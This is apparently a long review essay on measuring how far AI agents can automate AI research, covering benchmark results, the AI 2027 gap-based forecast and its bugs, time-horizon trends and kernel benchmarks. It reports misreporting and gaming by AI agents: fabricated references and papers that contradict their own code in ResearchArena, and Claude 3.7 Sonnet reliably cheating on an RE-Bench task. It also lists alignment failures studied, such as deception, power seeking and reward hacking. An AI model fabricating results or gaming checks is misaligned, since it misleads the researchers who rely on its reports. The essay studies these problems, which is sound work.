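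The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews so others can check their interpretation. The results also cover only models that already have successors. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model.

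Open-ended research may also matter less to AI progress than the experiment assumes. As described earlier, Clark thinks most progress comes from methodical scaling and repair. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow work with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that this would produce explosive progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions.

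### Papers that agents wrote for reviewers

The best-known evidence that agents can do more is the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It proposes ideas within a given field, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. *Nature* published the work in March 2026 as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), with the authors in a different order.

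The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the system's three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short of it. The team withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as planned, but the organisers said they would otherwise in all likelihood have accepted it.

This success under blind review was real but modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for it. The workshop also invited negative results, which suited the successful paper. People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced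 the same papers among others, at a higher total cost. In that case, someone would still have had to find the good papers.

Peer review is also a noisy test. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

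Yamada and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer and used it to show that the AI Scientist's papers get better with newer models. On 2025 papers the reviewer's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, is 66%. Human reviewers in one of the NeurIPS experiments had the same balanced accuracy, but they wrongly accepted 17% of the bad papers and wrongly rejected 52% of the good ones, while the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of the bad papers and wrongly rejected 17% of the good ones. Its high rate of wrong acceptances makes it poorly suited to evaluating a system that may write many bad papers.

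*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a review can miss if it looks only at the paper. In the study's simple harness, ResearchArena, an agent receives a research area, such as computer vision or operating system design, and does everything else itself. Three agents each made three attempts per area in 13 areas, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, scored the manuscripts out of 10. The agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the human researchers inspected each one.

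| ResearchArena result | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that do not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

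When the reviewing tool scored only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. But the tool barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Its average score was 5.59 for accepted ICLR papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. It also recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

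None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. More powerful chips did not help Codex, whose average score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Codex rarely fabricated anything, but it often presented its work as a pilot study and stopped there. The agents in the shadow evaluations were similarly honest about results too thin to publish. Their final drafts contained no fabrication, perhaps because the model was newer or because the main agent was explicitly told to double-check its subagents' work.

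### Automated alignment researchers

The same model that failed the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8, did very well at another kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, had agents look for training methods that correct bad behaviour in small language models. They chose ten failures:

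- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards)
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score, and post the result to a shared leaderboard. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks, and its score on each was how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have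 an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' methods generalised beyond particular tests. The best method for each of the ten failures improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

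For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison heavily favours the agents. The agents could see a score and try again, and the reported result is the best of roughly 150 methods. The researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and could not revise any of them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat it as a direct comparison. They point out that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid the researchers $150.

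The scoring also removed most of the decisions that Opus 4.8 had failed at in the shadow evaluations. An agent with a leaderboard doesn't have to judge whether its result is good enough or whether to abandon an approach, because it gets a score within the hour. People had already chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks, and decided how to combine the scores. The quality of that work mattered, since methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can search for solutions, but weak evidence that they can decide what would count as a solution.

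Even within alignment research, many questions have no score to aim for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of the work are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise. An agent's research could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe. With a hidden benchmark, at least some such errors would show up as a low score.

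### Measuring research taste

One measurable part of research taste is forecasting which experiments will work before running them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested this on eight Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Three models proposed 288 changes to working solutions, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then ran them. Five models predicted each new score from the code and the proposed change.

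The main measure was R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain. Random guesses would score about 0, and predictions that rose exactly in line with the results would score 1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, Claude Fable 5.1 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra 0.38, while the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.18 and 0.13. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and Kimi K3 was right 69% of the time.

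With an R² of 0.49, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first would deliver on average 70% (√0.49) of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. This assumes that predictions and results follow a simple bell-curve pattern. A company that can run only one experiment in ten would gain a good deal from using the model to choose which ones to run.

But the skill varies widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average, so a model may undervalue the ideas that matter most. Bansal and colleagues compare the models with actual results and with chance, but not with human experts,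 so we can't tell from this test whether 0.49 is better or worse than a good researcher's intuition. They also cite earlier studies in which models chose the better of two ideas more often than chance. For research ideas, the best results came from models trained on the outcomes of past experiments.

Another part of taste is choosing a direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not lead to better results, so people's sense of direction added nothing measurable on problems with a score. However, all the agents had first read the same human literature.

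A third test, *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), concerns judgement inside an unfinished project. It uses 75 requests that researchers had made to agents during their own work. The agent receives the project as it stood when the request was made, including old drafts and failed attempts, with a summary of the decisions still in force. It passes a task only if it meets every item on a checklist. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Designing studies and executing experiments were among the three hardest stages for every model.

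Three weaker models passed about 69% of the tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general good practice. When the checklist also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, they passed between 28% and 40%. In one task, two agents both got a broken training run working again, but one of them had changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated errors, so it no longer followed the paper the project was based on. A test that checked only whether the program ran would have passed both. ARE-bench measures whether an agent can take a sensible next step, but a person still chooses the request, so it doesn't test whether the agent can decide which step to take.

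### What a pass would require

Passing one of these tests would not yet show that an agent can do open-ended research. Shadow evaluations come closest, and their weaknesses suggest how to build a better test.

The agent should receive a question and a budget, but no metric. It should have to state early what evidence would answer the question, and it should be free to report that it found no answer. Otherwise the test rewards agents for turning failed projects into papers, as the TabPFN agent did.

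The questions should come from unpublished work, and there should be many more than two. Even with 20 questions, an agent that passed 16 could have a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. Experts need days to grade each paper, so a test this large would take a lot of their time. Automated reviewers could help with the first reading, but the ones described here accept too many bad papers to make the final decision.

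A human team that has not seen the original paper should attempt the same questions with the same budget. Graders could then compare the team's papers with the agent's without knowing which is which. This would reduce the bias in the present design and show how often competent people fail. The agent should submit one paper per question and choose it without help, because a person who picks the best of several is doing part of the research.

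Graders also need the code and logs, since ResearchArena's papers looked much better when judged without them. Logs also help show whether an agent failed because it could not do the research or because a CAPTCHA kept it off a website, an example from *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Lastly, someone should rerun the main result on new data or a larger model. In a shadow evaluation, the original authors are well placed to do this because they already have the data, the code and their own answer for comparison.

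## The gaps left after saturation, and attempts to measure them in months

Premise 2 depends on a finite list of gaps. One is working without a score, and the shadow evaluations suggest that this gap is still open. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, has tried to list the others and estimate how long each would take to close.

### Lifland's argument

Lifland set out his reasoning in an online discussion before the forecast appeared. He called it the "benchmarks + gaps" argument, and it has six steps.

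1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland's was AI that makes algorithmic progress about five times faster than it would be without any AI built after 2024. He argued that nearly full automation of research engineering would be enough, provided the AI also had the research taste of a middling researcher at a leading company.
2. Choose the benchmark that most resembles the work. He thought this was RE-Bench.
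3. Extrapolate the scores. He put the chance of saturation by the end of 2025 at roughly 50%.
4. List what an agent with a saturated score would still be unable to do.
5. Estimate how long developers would need to close those gaps. He thought they could plausibly do it by the end of 2028.
6. Argue from faster research to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything people can. He thought this might take about another year.

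He considered step 5 the most important, but he was very unsure of it because there was little data on how fast agents were closing any of the gaps. He expected the argument to become stronger as researchers built harder benchmarks and could watch the gaps close.

The April 2025 forecast by Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch simulates steps 2 to 5. It ends at the superhuman coder, which doesn't have to choose the experiments, so even if the forecast were exactly right, part of premise 2 would remain untested.

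### Seven gaps

The simulation starts from the date when an agent scores 1.5 on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic count only five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because models could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

For each gap, the forecasters wrote a milestone that would show developers had closed it. The milestones are cumulative, so an agent that meets the one for working without tests must also handle month-long projects and large codebases. The forecasters then estimated how many months each gap would take to close if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace.

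| Gap | What the agent must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Coding projects of about a month, with tests provided and 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebase size | Changes to files totalling more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | The same work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
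| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

**Task length.** An RE-Bench task takes a day, but building the software to train a new kind of model can take an engineer a month. Lifland guessed that an agent that saturates RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours. The middle of his range for the required horizon is about 89 working hours, which is roughly 35 times as long, or five doublings. At his central guess of three months per doubling, closing the gap would take about 15 months. The simulation also lets the doubling time shrink or grow, and its median for closing the gap is 18 months.

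One gap is codebase size. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code, but fixing a fault in a company's training software may require an agent to understand hundreds of thousands of lines that other people wrote. Lifland treated this as two more doublings, or six months, then halved that estimate because no other part of the task gets harder. FutureSearch thought an agent might need to understand a million lines, and developers might have to create artificial training examples of that size.

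These figures are rough even where they rest on data. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a month-long project involves changing 10,000 lines, reasoning that a month is 20 times as long as an eight-hour task. But at 250 lines per eight-hour task, that multiplier gives 5,000 lines, half their estimate.

**Missing feedback.** A manager might ask an engineer to make training runs crash less often, without saying how to measure success. Lifland first estimated that losing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would set agents back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real projects are much harder to evaluate than RE-Bench without its scorer. He then kept only 10 to 50% of the result because agents would have learned some of the skill while closing the earlier gaps. He asked a language model to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months.

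Jurkovic used METR's ratings of how "messy" its tasks were, meaning how much they resembled real work with unclear goals and poor feedback. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks was about 15 months behind the rate on cleaner ones. On longer tasks the lag was about seven months. He still settled on three months, because he expected agents to have closed around half of this gap by the time they could do very long projects.

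**Parallel projects.** A company may use separate codebases for training, experiments and data analysis, and a new file format in the training code can break the other two. All the forecasters thought an agent that could manage a huge codebase would already have most of the skill needed to work across several.

**Specialisation.** Some skills are rare outside AI companies, such as writing low-level code for particular chips and running large clusters. Jurkovic allowed only 0.4 months, or about 12 days, for closing this gap, because training a capable model on a company's own tasks usually doesn't take long.

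**Cost and speed.** An agent that can do everything above might still cost more than an engineer. Lifland and FutureSearch cite an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year. At that rate, costs fall 30-fold in about ten and a half months.

**Unknowns.** FutureSearch allowed almost three times as long for unknowns as Lifland did. The allowance is an attempt to deal with the "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues describe. A few extra months would cover a handful of forgotten skills but would not be enough if automation kept exposing new gaps.

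### Why adding the medians is misleading

The table sums the forecasters' median estimates for each gap. Their median estimates of the total are higher, because each gap could take a little less time than expected or much more.

Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, and the median total is 10. If both gaps always took the same time, the possible totals would be 2, 6 and 18, and the median total would be 6, the sum of the medians. Lifland and Jurkovic assume a correlation of 0.7 between gaps, because the same improvement in AI would probably help with several of them. The median total for Lifland's estimates is therefore somewhat above 42.5 months.

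The correlation also makes the range very wide, because the gaps could all be easy or all be hard. If they were perfectly correlated, Lifland's 80% interval would run from about 6 months to almost 25 years. Much of this width comes from multiplying guesses. His interval for missing feedback combines three uncertain factors, and its upper end is 56 times its lower end.

### Help from AI along the way

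A month of progress at the 2024 pace may take less than a calendar month if AI is speeding up the research. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore let the speed of algorithmic progress rise gradually as agents close the gaps. They guessed that when RE-Bench saturated, algorithmic progress would be 5 to 60% faster than in 2024. Once a superhuman coder existed, progress would be 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's median estimate and 8.5 times in Lifland's. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to computing power, which AI research does not speed up.

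The simulation also accounts for slower growth in computing power from 2029 and for companies having better models than they have released. In April 2025 the median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

In May, Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80% interval from February 2026 to 2095. The largest change, which added eight months, was to account better for diminishing returns as software improvements become harder to find.

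In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, which is the multiplier minus one. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, then halfway through the gaps it should be

1 + (1.1 − 1) × ((8.5 − 1) / (1.1 − 1))^0.5 = 1.87.

The code left out the subtraction and the addition, and computed

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06.

Both versions have the same start and end values, but in the faulty one AI provides a lot of help much sooner. With these multipliers, and algorithms counting for half of progress, 42.5 months of work takes about 28 calendar months under the intended formula and about 22 under the faulty one. Lifland and Jurkovic say the bug changed the median in the full simulation by about nine months.

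They disclosed a second mistake at the same time. Lifland had estimated the cost and speed gap from how fast AI gets cheaper, but a superhuman coder is defined by its speed and the number of copies. He now assumes that making one worker 30 times as fast is worth 30², or 900, extra workers in parallel, so 30 copies at that speed are worth 27,000 workers. Recalculating gives a gap of 0.7 years using RE-Bench trends or 1.9 years using Epoch AI's price data, compared with his original 6.9 months.

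### How much of it is guesswork

A physicist who blogs as titotal (2025) examined the code and found, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that the simulation never uses the curve the forecasters fitted to RE-Bench scores. That curve put saturation between early 2026 and early 2027, but the forecasters entered their own ranges instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

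The curve depends on an assumption about the highest possible score. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2 and reported that varying it between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But with any ceiling below 1.5, agents would never reach saturation. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve flattened close to the scores agents already had.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of around 0.5 makes no sense when the reference solutions already score 1. They are right, and titotal didn't believe in the low ceiling either, but the exercise shows that nobody could tell from the early scores where progress would stop. Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but accepted that they should have said more clearly that they had done so, and that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model.

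The forecast also has internal problems. For the codebase gap, Lifland assumed that task length would double every three months. But the simulation already has that doubling time when RE-Bench saturates, and in the scenario where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time should be well below three months by the time agents reach the codebase gap. titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it made AI progress about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%.

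The gap estimates are harder to criticise in detail because they concern technology that doesn't exist yet and nobody can check them against data. This is titotal's main objection to them. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that no better model existed. They have since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

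The estimates are still useful as a record of what informed people believed. FutureSearch used the same list as Jurkovic and arrived at more than twice his total, mostly because of codebase size, missing feedback and unknowns. They therefore disagree about how far skill on clean, well-tested tasks carries over to other work.

### Inventing a new paradigm

The list does not include inventing a new paradigm, a new basic approach to AI, as large language models once were. In the discussion of Lifland's argument, one critic suggested this might be the most important gap. RE-Bench tasks are much more straightforward than inventing a new approach. If AGI requires a new paradigm, and only a system built on that paradigm can invent new paradigms, then automating today's engineering might speed up the less important part of research.

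His example was belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network by passing messages between neighbouring points. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced it in 1982. It needed so little computation that people could have used it decades earlier, so faster coding or more computing power would not obviously have produced it sooner.

In fact the method had already existed for twenty years. The statistician Radford Neal replied that Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted messages, and that he had recognised the connection only in 1996. An AI system that had read both literatures might have found the connection much earlier. Another participant added that the big advance was to use the approximate method on all sorts of probability problems, which neither man had done. Gallager had applied it to one kind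 of problem, while Pearl wanted exact answers and limited himself to networks without loops.

This history weakens the objection, because some conceptual advances do come from connecting published ideas. But a connection between two ideas is much easier to see after somebody has shown it, and Prime Intellect's speedrun agents, though skilled at combining methods, still depended on new human records.

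Kokotajlo thought new paradigms belonged on the list, but not in a prominent place. He doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between old and new concepts, and pointed out that experts had repeatedly named things language models would never do, and the models had done them a year or two later. Lifland answered that quick, cheap experiments would make new paradigms more frequent even if AI didn't think of them.

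Lifland's answer works for his own forecast, which covers only coding, but it gives less support to premise 2. If people must still supply the occasional new paradigm, research is not fully automated, however fast everything else becomes.

### Clean tasks and messy work

The forecast relies on time horizons as well as RE-Bench, and both use tasks that are cleaner than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit's public record of its measurements, explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. The human times come from skilled contractors who have never seen the project. A two-hour task would therefore take a new hire two hours, but someone who knows the code might finish much sooner.

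METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace an engineer for a day.

Participants in the discussion of the AI 2027 forecast objected more broadly that measuring time horizons on writing, graphic design or forecasting would produce completely different curves, so the date on which one curve reaches a year is of little use for predicting when AI research will be automated. METR's later work partly supports this. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar exponential rates but from very different levels, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

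Two forecasters can therefore agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, whose timelines differ in large part because they disagree about how informative benchmarks are about progress towards human-level AI.

Newer evidence suggests that the difference between clean and messy work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use their own AI. Agents at these companies could complete only far shorter tasks than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would suggest. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon on real internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections, so it was falling further behind them. Naam's comparison covers only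 a few months and relies on the companies' own records, but it covers real work at AI companies, which METR's tasks only approximate.

METR has begun to test judgement directly. In November 2026 it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff assess the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit FutureSearch's estimates better than the others, because FutureSearch expected the longest gap to be missing feedback, while Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to be task length.

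### Time horizons since the forecast

When Lifland and Jurkovic published, the longest 80% time horizon was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of 4.5 months.

The faster trend continued. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates from METR's January 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and they can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share of their computing power.

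METR's values come from a fitted curve. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h has a 50% chance by definition. Lifland and Jurkovic report that going from 50% to 80% success cuts the horizon about fivefold, which makes b about 0.86.

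We can use this curve to compare the forecast with later models. Lifland guessed that an agent saturating RE-Bench would succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks, which implies a 50% horizon of about 13 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its record in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. By this measure, agents reached roughly the forecast's starting point in early 2026, which is consistent with the fitted curve. The comparison overstates the agents' abilities, because Lifland had in mind the time that top experts would take, and METR's contractors are slower. It is also indirect, because METR now uses RE-Bench as one part of a larger set of tasks, and a model's horizon depends mostly on the other tasks.

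The forecasters seem to have underestimated how much AI would help by this stage. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That figure covers all progress at one company, whereas the forecast's 5 to 60% covered only algorithmic progress.

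When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. Estimates were already imprecise for weaker models. For Claude Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

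Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive, because somebody has to design each month-long task and several professionals then have to spend a month each on it to establish how long it takes. METR extended its range in November 2026 with more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR can still measure the newest models, but the human times for very long tasks are more likely to be estimates than times recorded from actual attempts.

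Equal ratios of time may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this range. For longer tasks, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of time, so the usual extrapolation is more reasonable there, at least within the range of the data.

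### What replaced the list of gaps

In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the method with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has no RE-Bench step and no separate gaps. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which the forecasters judge that AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone, the automated coder, does not require the thirtyfold speed and numbers of a superhuman coder.

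The new model covers what the old list left out. After coding, it simulates how AI acquires research taste, up to the point where a system matches the best human researcher and can run AI research alone. It also treats experimental compute as a separate input, so faster coding helps less and less once researchers are waiting for chips.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The simpler of the two April 2025 methods, which extrapolated time horizons without listing gaps, had predicted January 2027. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years' difference to a smaller contribution from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff accounts for another year, the limit on experiments for one more, and revised estimates, mainly of how horizons grow, for the last. Very little of the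 change came from new evidence about what agents can do.

Forecasters who use time horizons still have to allow for the gaps when they choose the required horizon. In May 2025, Lifland preferred the gap method because it estimated the gaps explicitly instead of adjusting the required horizon to allow for them. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. His date for the automated coder is also five years later if horizons grow at a steady exponential rate than if each doubling is easier than the last.

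Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. The speedup on real projects already reflects the effects of large codebases, vague instructions and missing tests, so nobody would have to estimate those gaps separately. But when he wrote this in December 2025, there was no series of good studies of the speedup to extrapolate from.

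## Hardware and network optimisation

Jurkovic allowed 12 days for the specialisation gap, which had to cover chip programming and running large clusters. Research benchmarks barely test these skills. An agent uses one chip in PostTrainBench and eight in the NanoGPT speedrun, but a frontier training run uses thousands, and someone has to make them work as a single machine.

### From one chip to thousands

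The lowest layer of this work is the kernel, a program that runs on the chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The engineer who writes it decides how to divide the calculation among the chip's many small processors, where to keep intermediate results, and how to fetch new data while a calculation is running. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ForgeKernel* that engineers have to make these decisions again for each operation, input size and chip, and that new model designs keep adding operations.

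For some operations, memory speed matters more than calculation speed. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) give an example in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* Updating the weights of a model with 14.7 billion parameters means moving six bytes per parameter, or 88 gigabytes. At about 1.5 terabytes a second, this should take 59 milliseconds. They measured 56, so a better kernel could save time only by moving fewer bytes.

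Memory is also a limit. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 take up two terabytes, which would fill 25 H100 chips and leave no room for the optimizer's data. Engineers can put different layers on different chips, split single matrices across chips, or spread out the "experts", blocks of weights that each handle only some of the tokens. Each method saves memory on each chip but makes the chips exchange more data.

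Chips in the same server, or node, exchange data over dedicated links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Data travel between nodes over a network, and large clusters commonly let network cards copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's, with little involvement from the main processors (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a production mixture-of-experts model in which communication took 43.6% of the forward pass, the stage of training in which the model computes its predictions. In other distributed workloads of this kind, communication took up to 47% of the total running time.

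Chips also have to wait for each other. *mKernel* (2026) combines computation with communication between chips in one kernel. It reports the time of the slowest chip, because the next layer can't start until that chip finishes. If each chip has an independent 0.1% chance of a delay in any training step, fewer than 1% of steps run late with eight chips, but 99.995% do with 10,000 (1 − 0.999^10,000).

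Breakdowns accumulate in the same way. If a chip fails on average once in five years, an eight-chip machine runs for more than seven months between failures, but a cluster of 16,000 chips has a failure about every 2.7 hours. After a failure, engineers restart the run from the last saved copy of the weights. If they save a copy every hour, they lose half an hour of work per failure on average, which adds up to nearly a fifth of the run. Saving every ten minutes cuts the loss to about 3%, but writing terabytes to storage that often also takes time. The failure rate is only illustrative, but at any similar rate, a day-long test on eight chips would rarely include a breakdown.

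Software can also cause failures on this scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

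Organising distributed training is hard to turn into a benchmark. In Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, the full account of Epoch AI's interviews, none of the eight researchers suggested a concrete test for it, although two stressed its importance. One said much of their work was dealing with problems in large clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention. Researchers who ran only small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task in itself.

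Cost is the other obstacle. A 10,000-chip cluster uses as many chip-hours in ten minutes as Fable 5's whole speedrun did, and a test of fault recovery would need the cluster for much longer. The test's builders would also have to cause faults deliberately and repeat the test often enough to get a reliable score.

### Kernel benchmarks

Kernels are much easier to test, because one chip is enough and the result is a running time. The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete models. For each one, an AI system has to write a kernel that runs faster than PyTorch, the usual software library for machine learning, and gives the same output.

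GPT-5.5's kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under KernelBench's own scoring. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned on a PyTorch setting that sends matrix multiplications to the chip's fastest units, a one-line change that practitioners commonly make. They also checked each kernel on larger, smaller and negative inputs. With these two corrections, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch, and none of the other six models did better.

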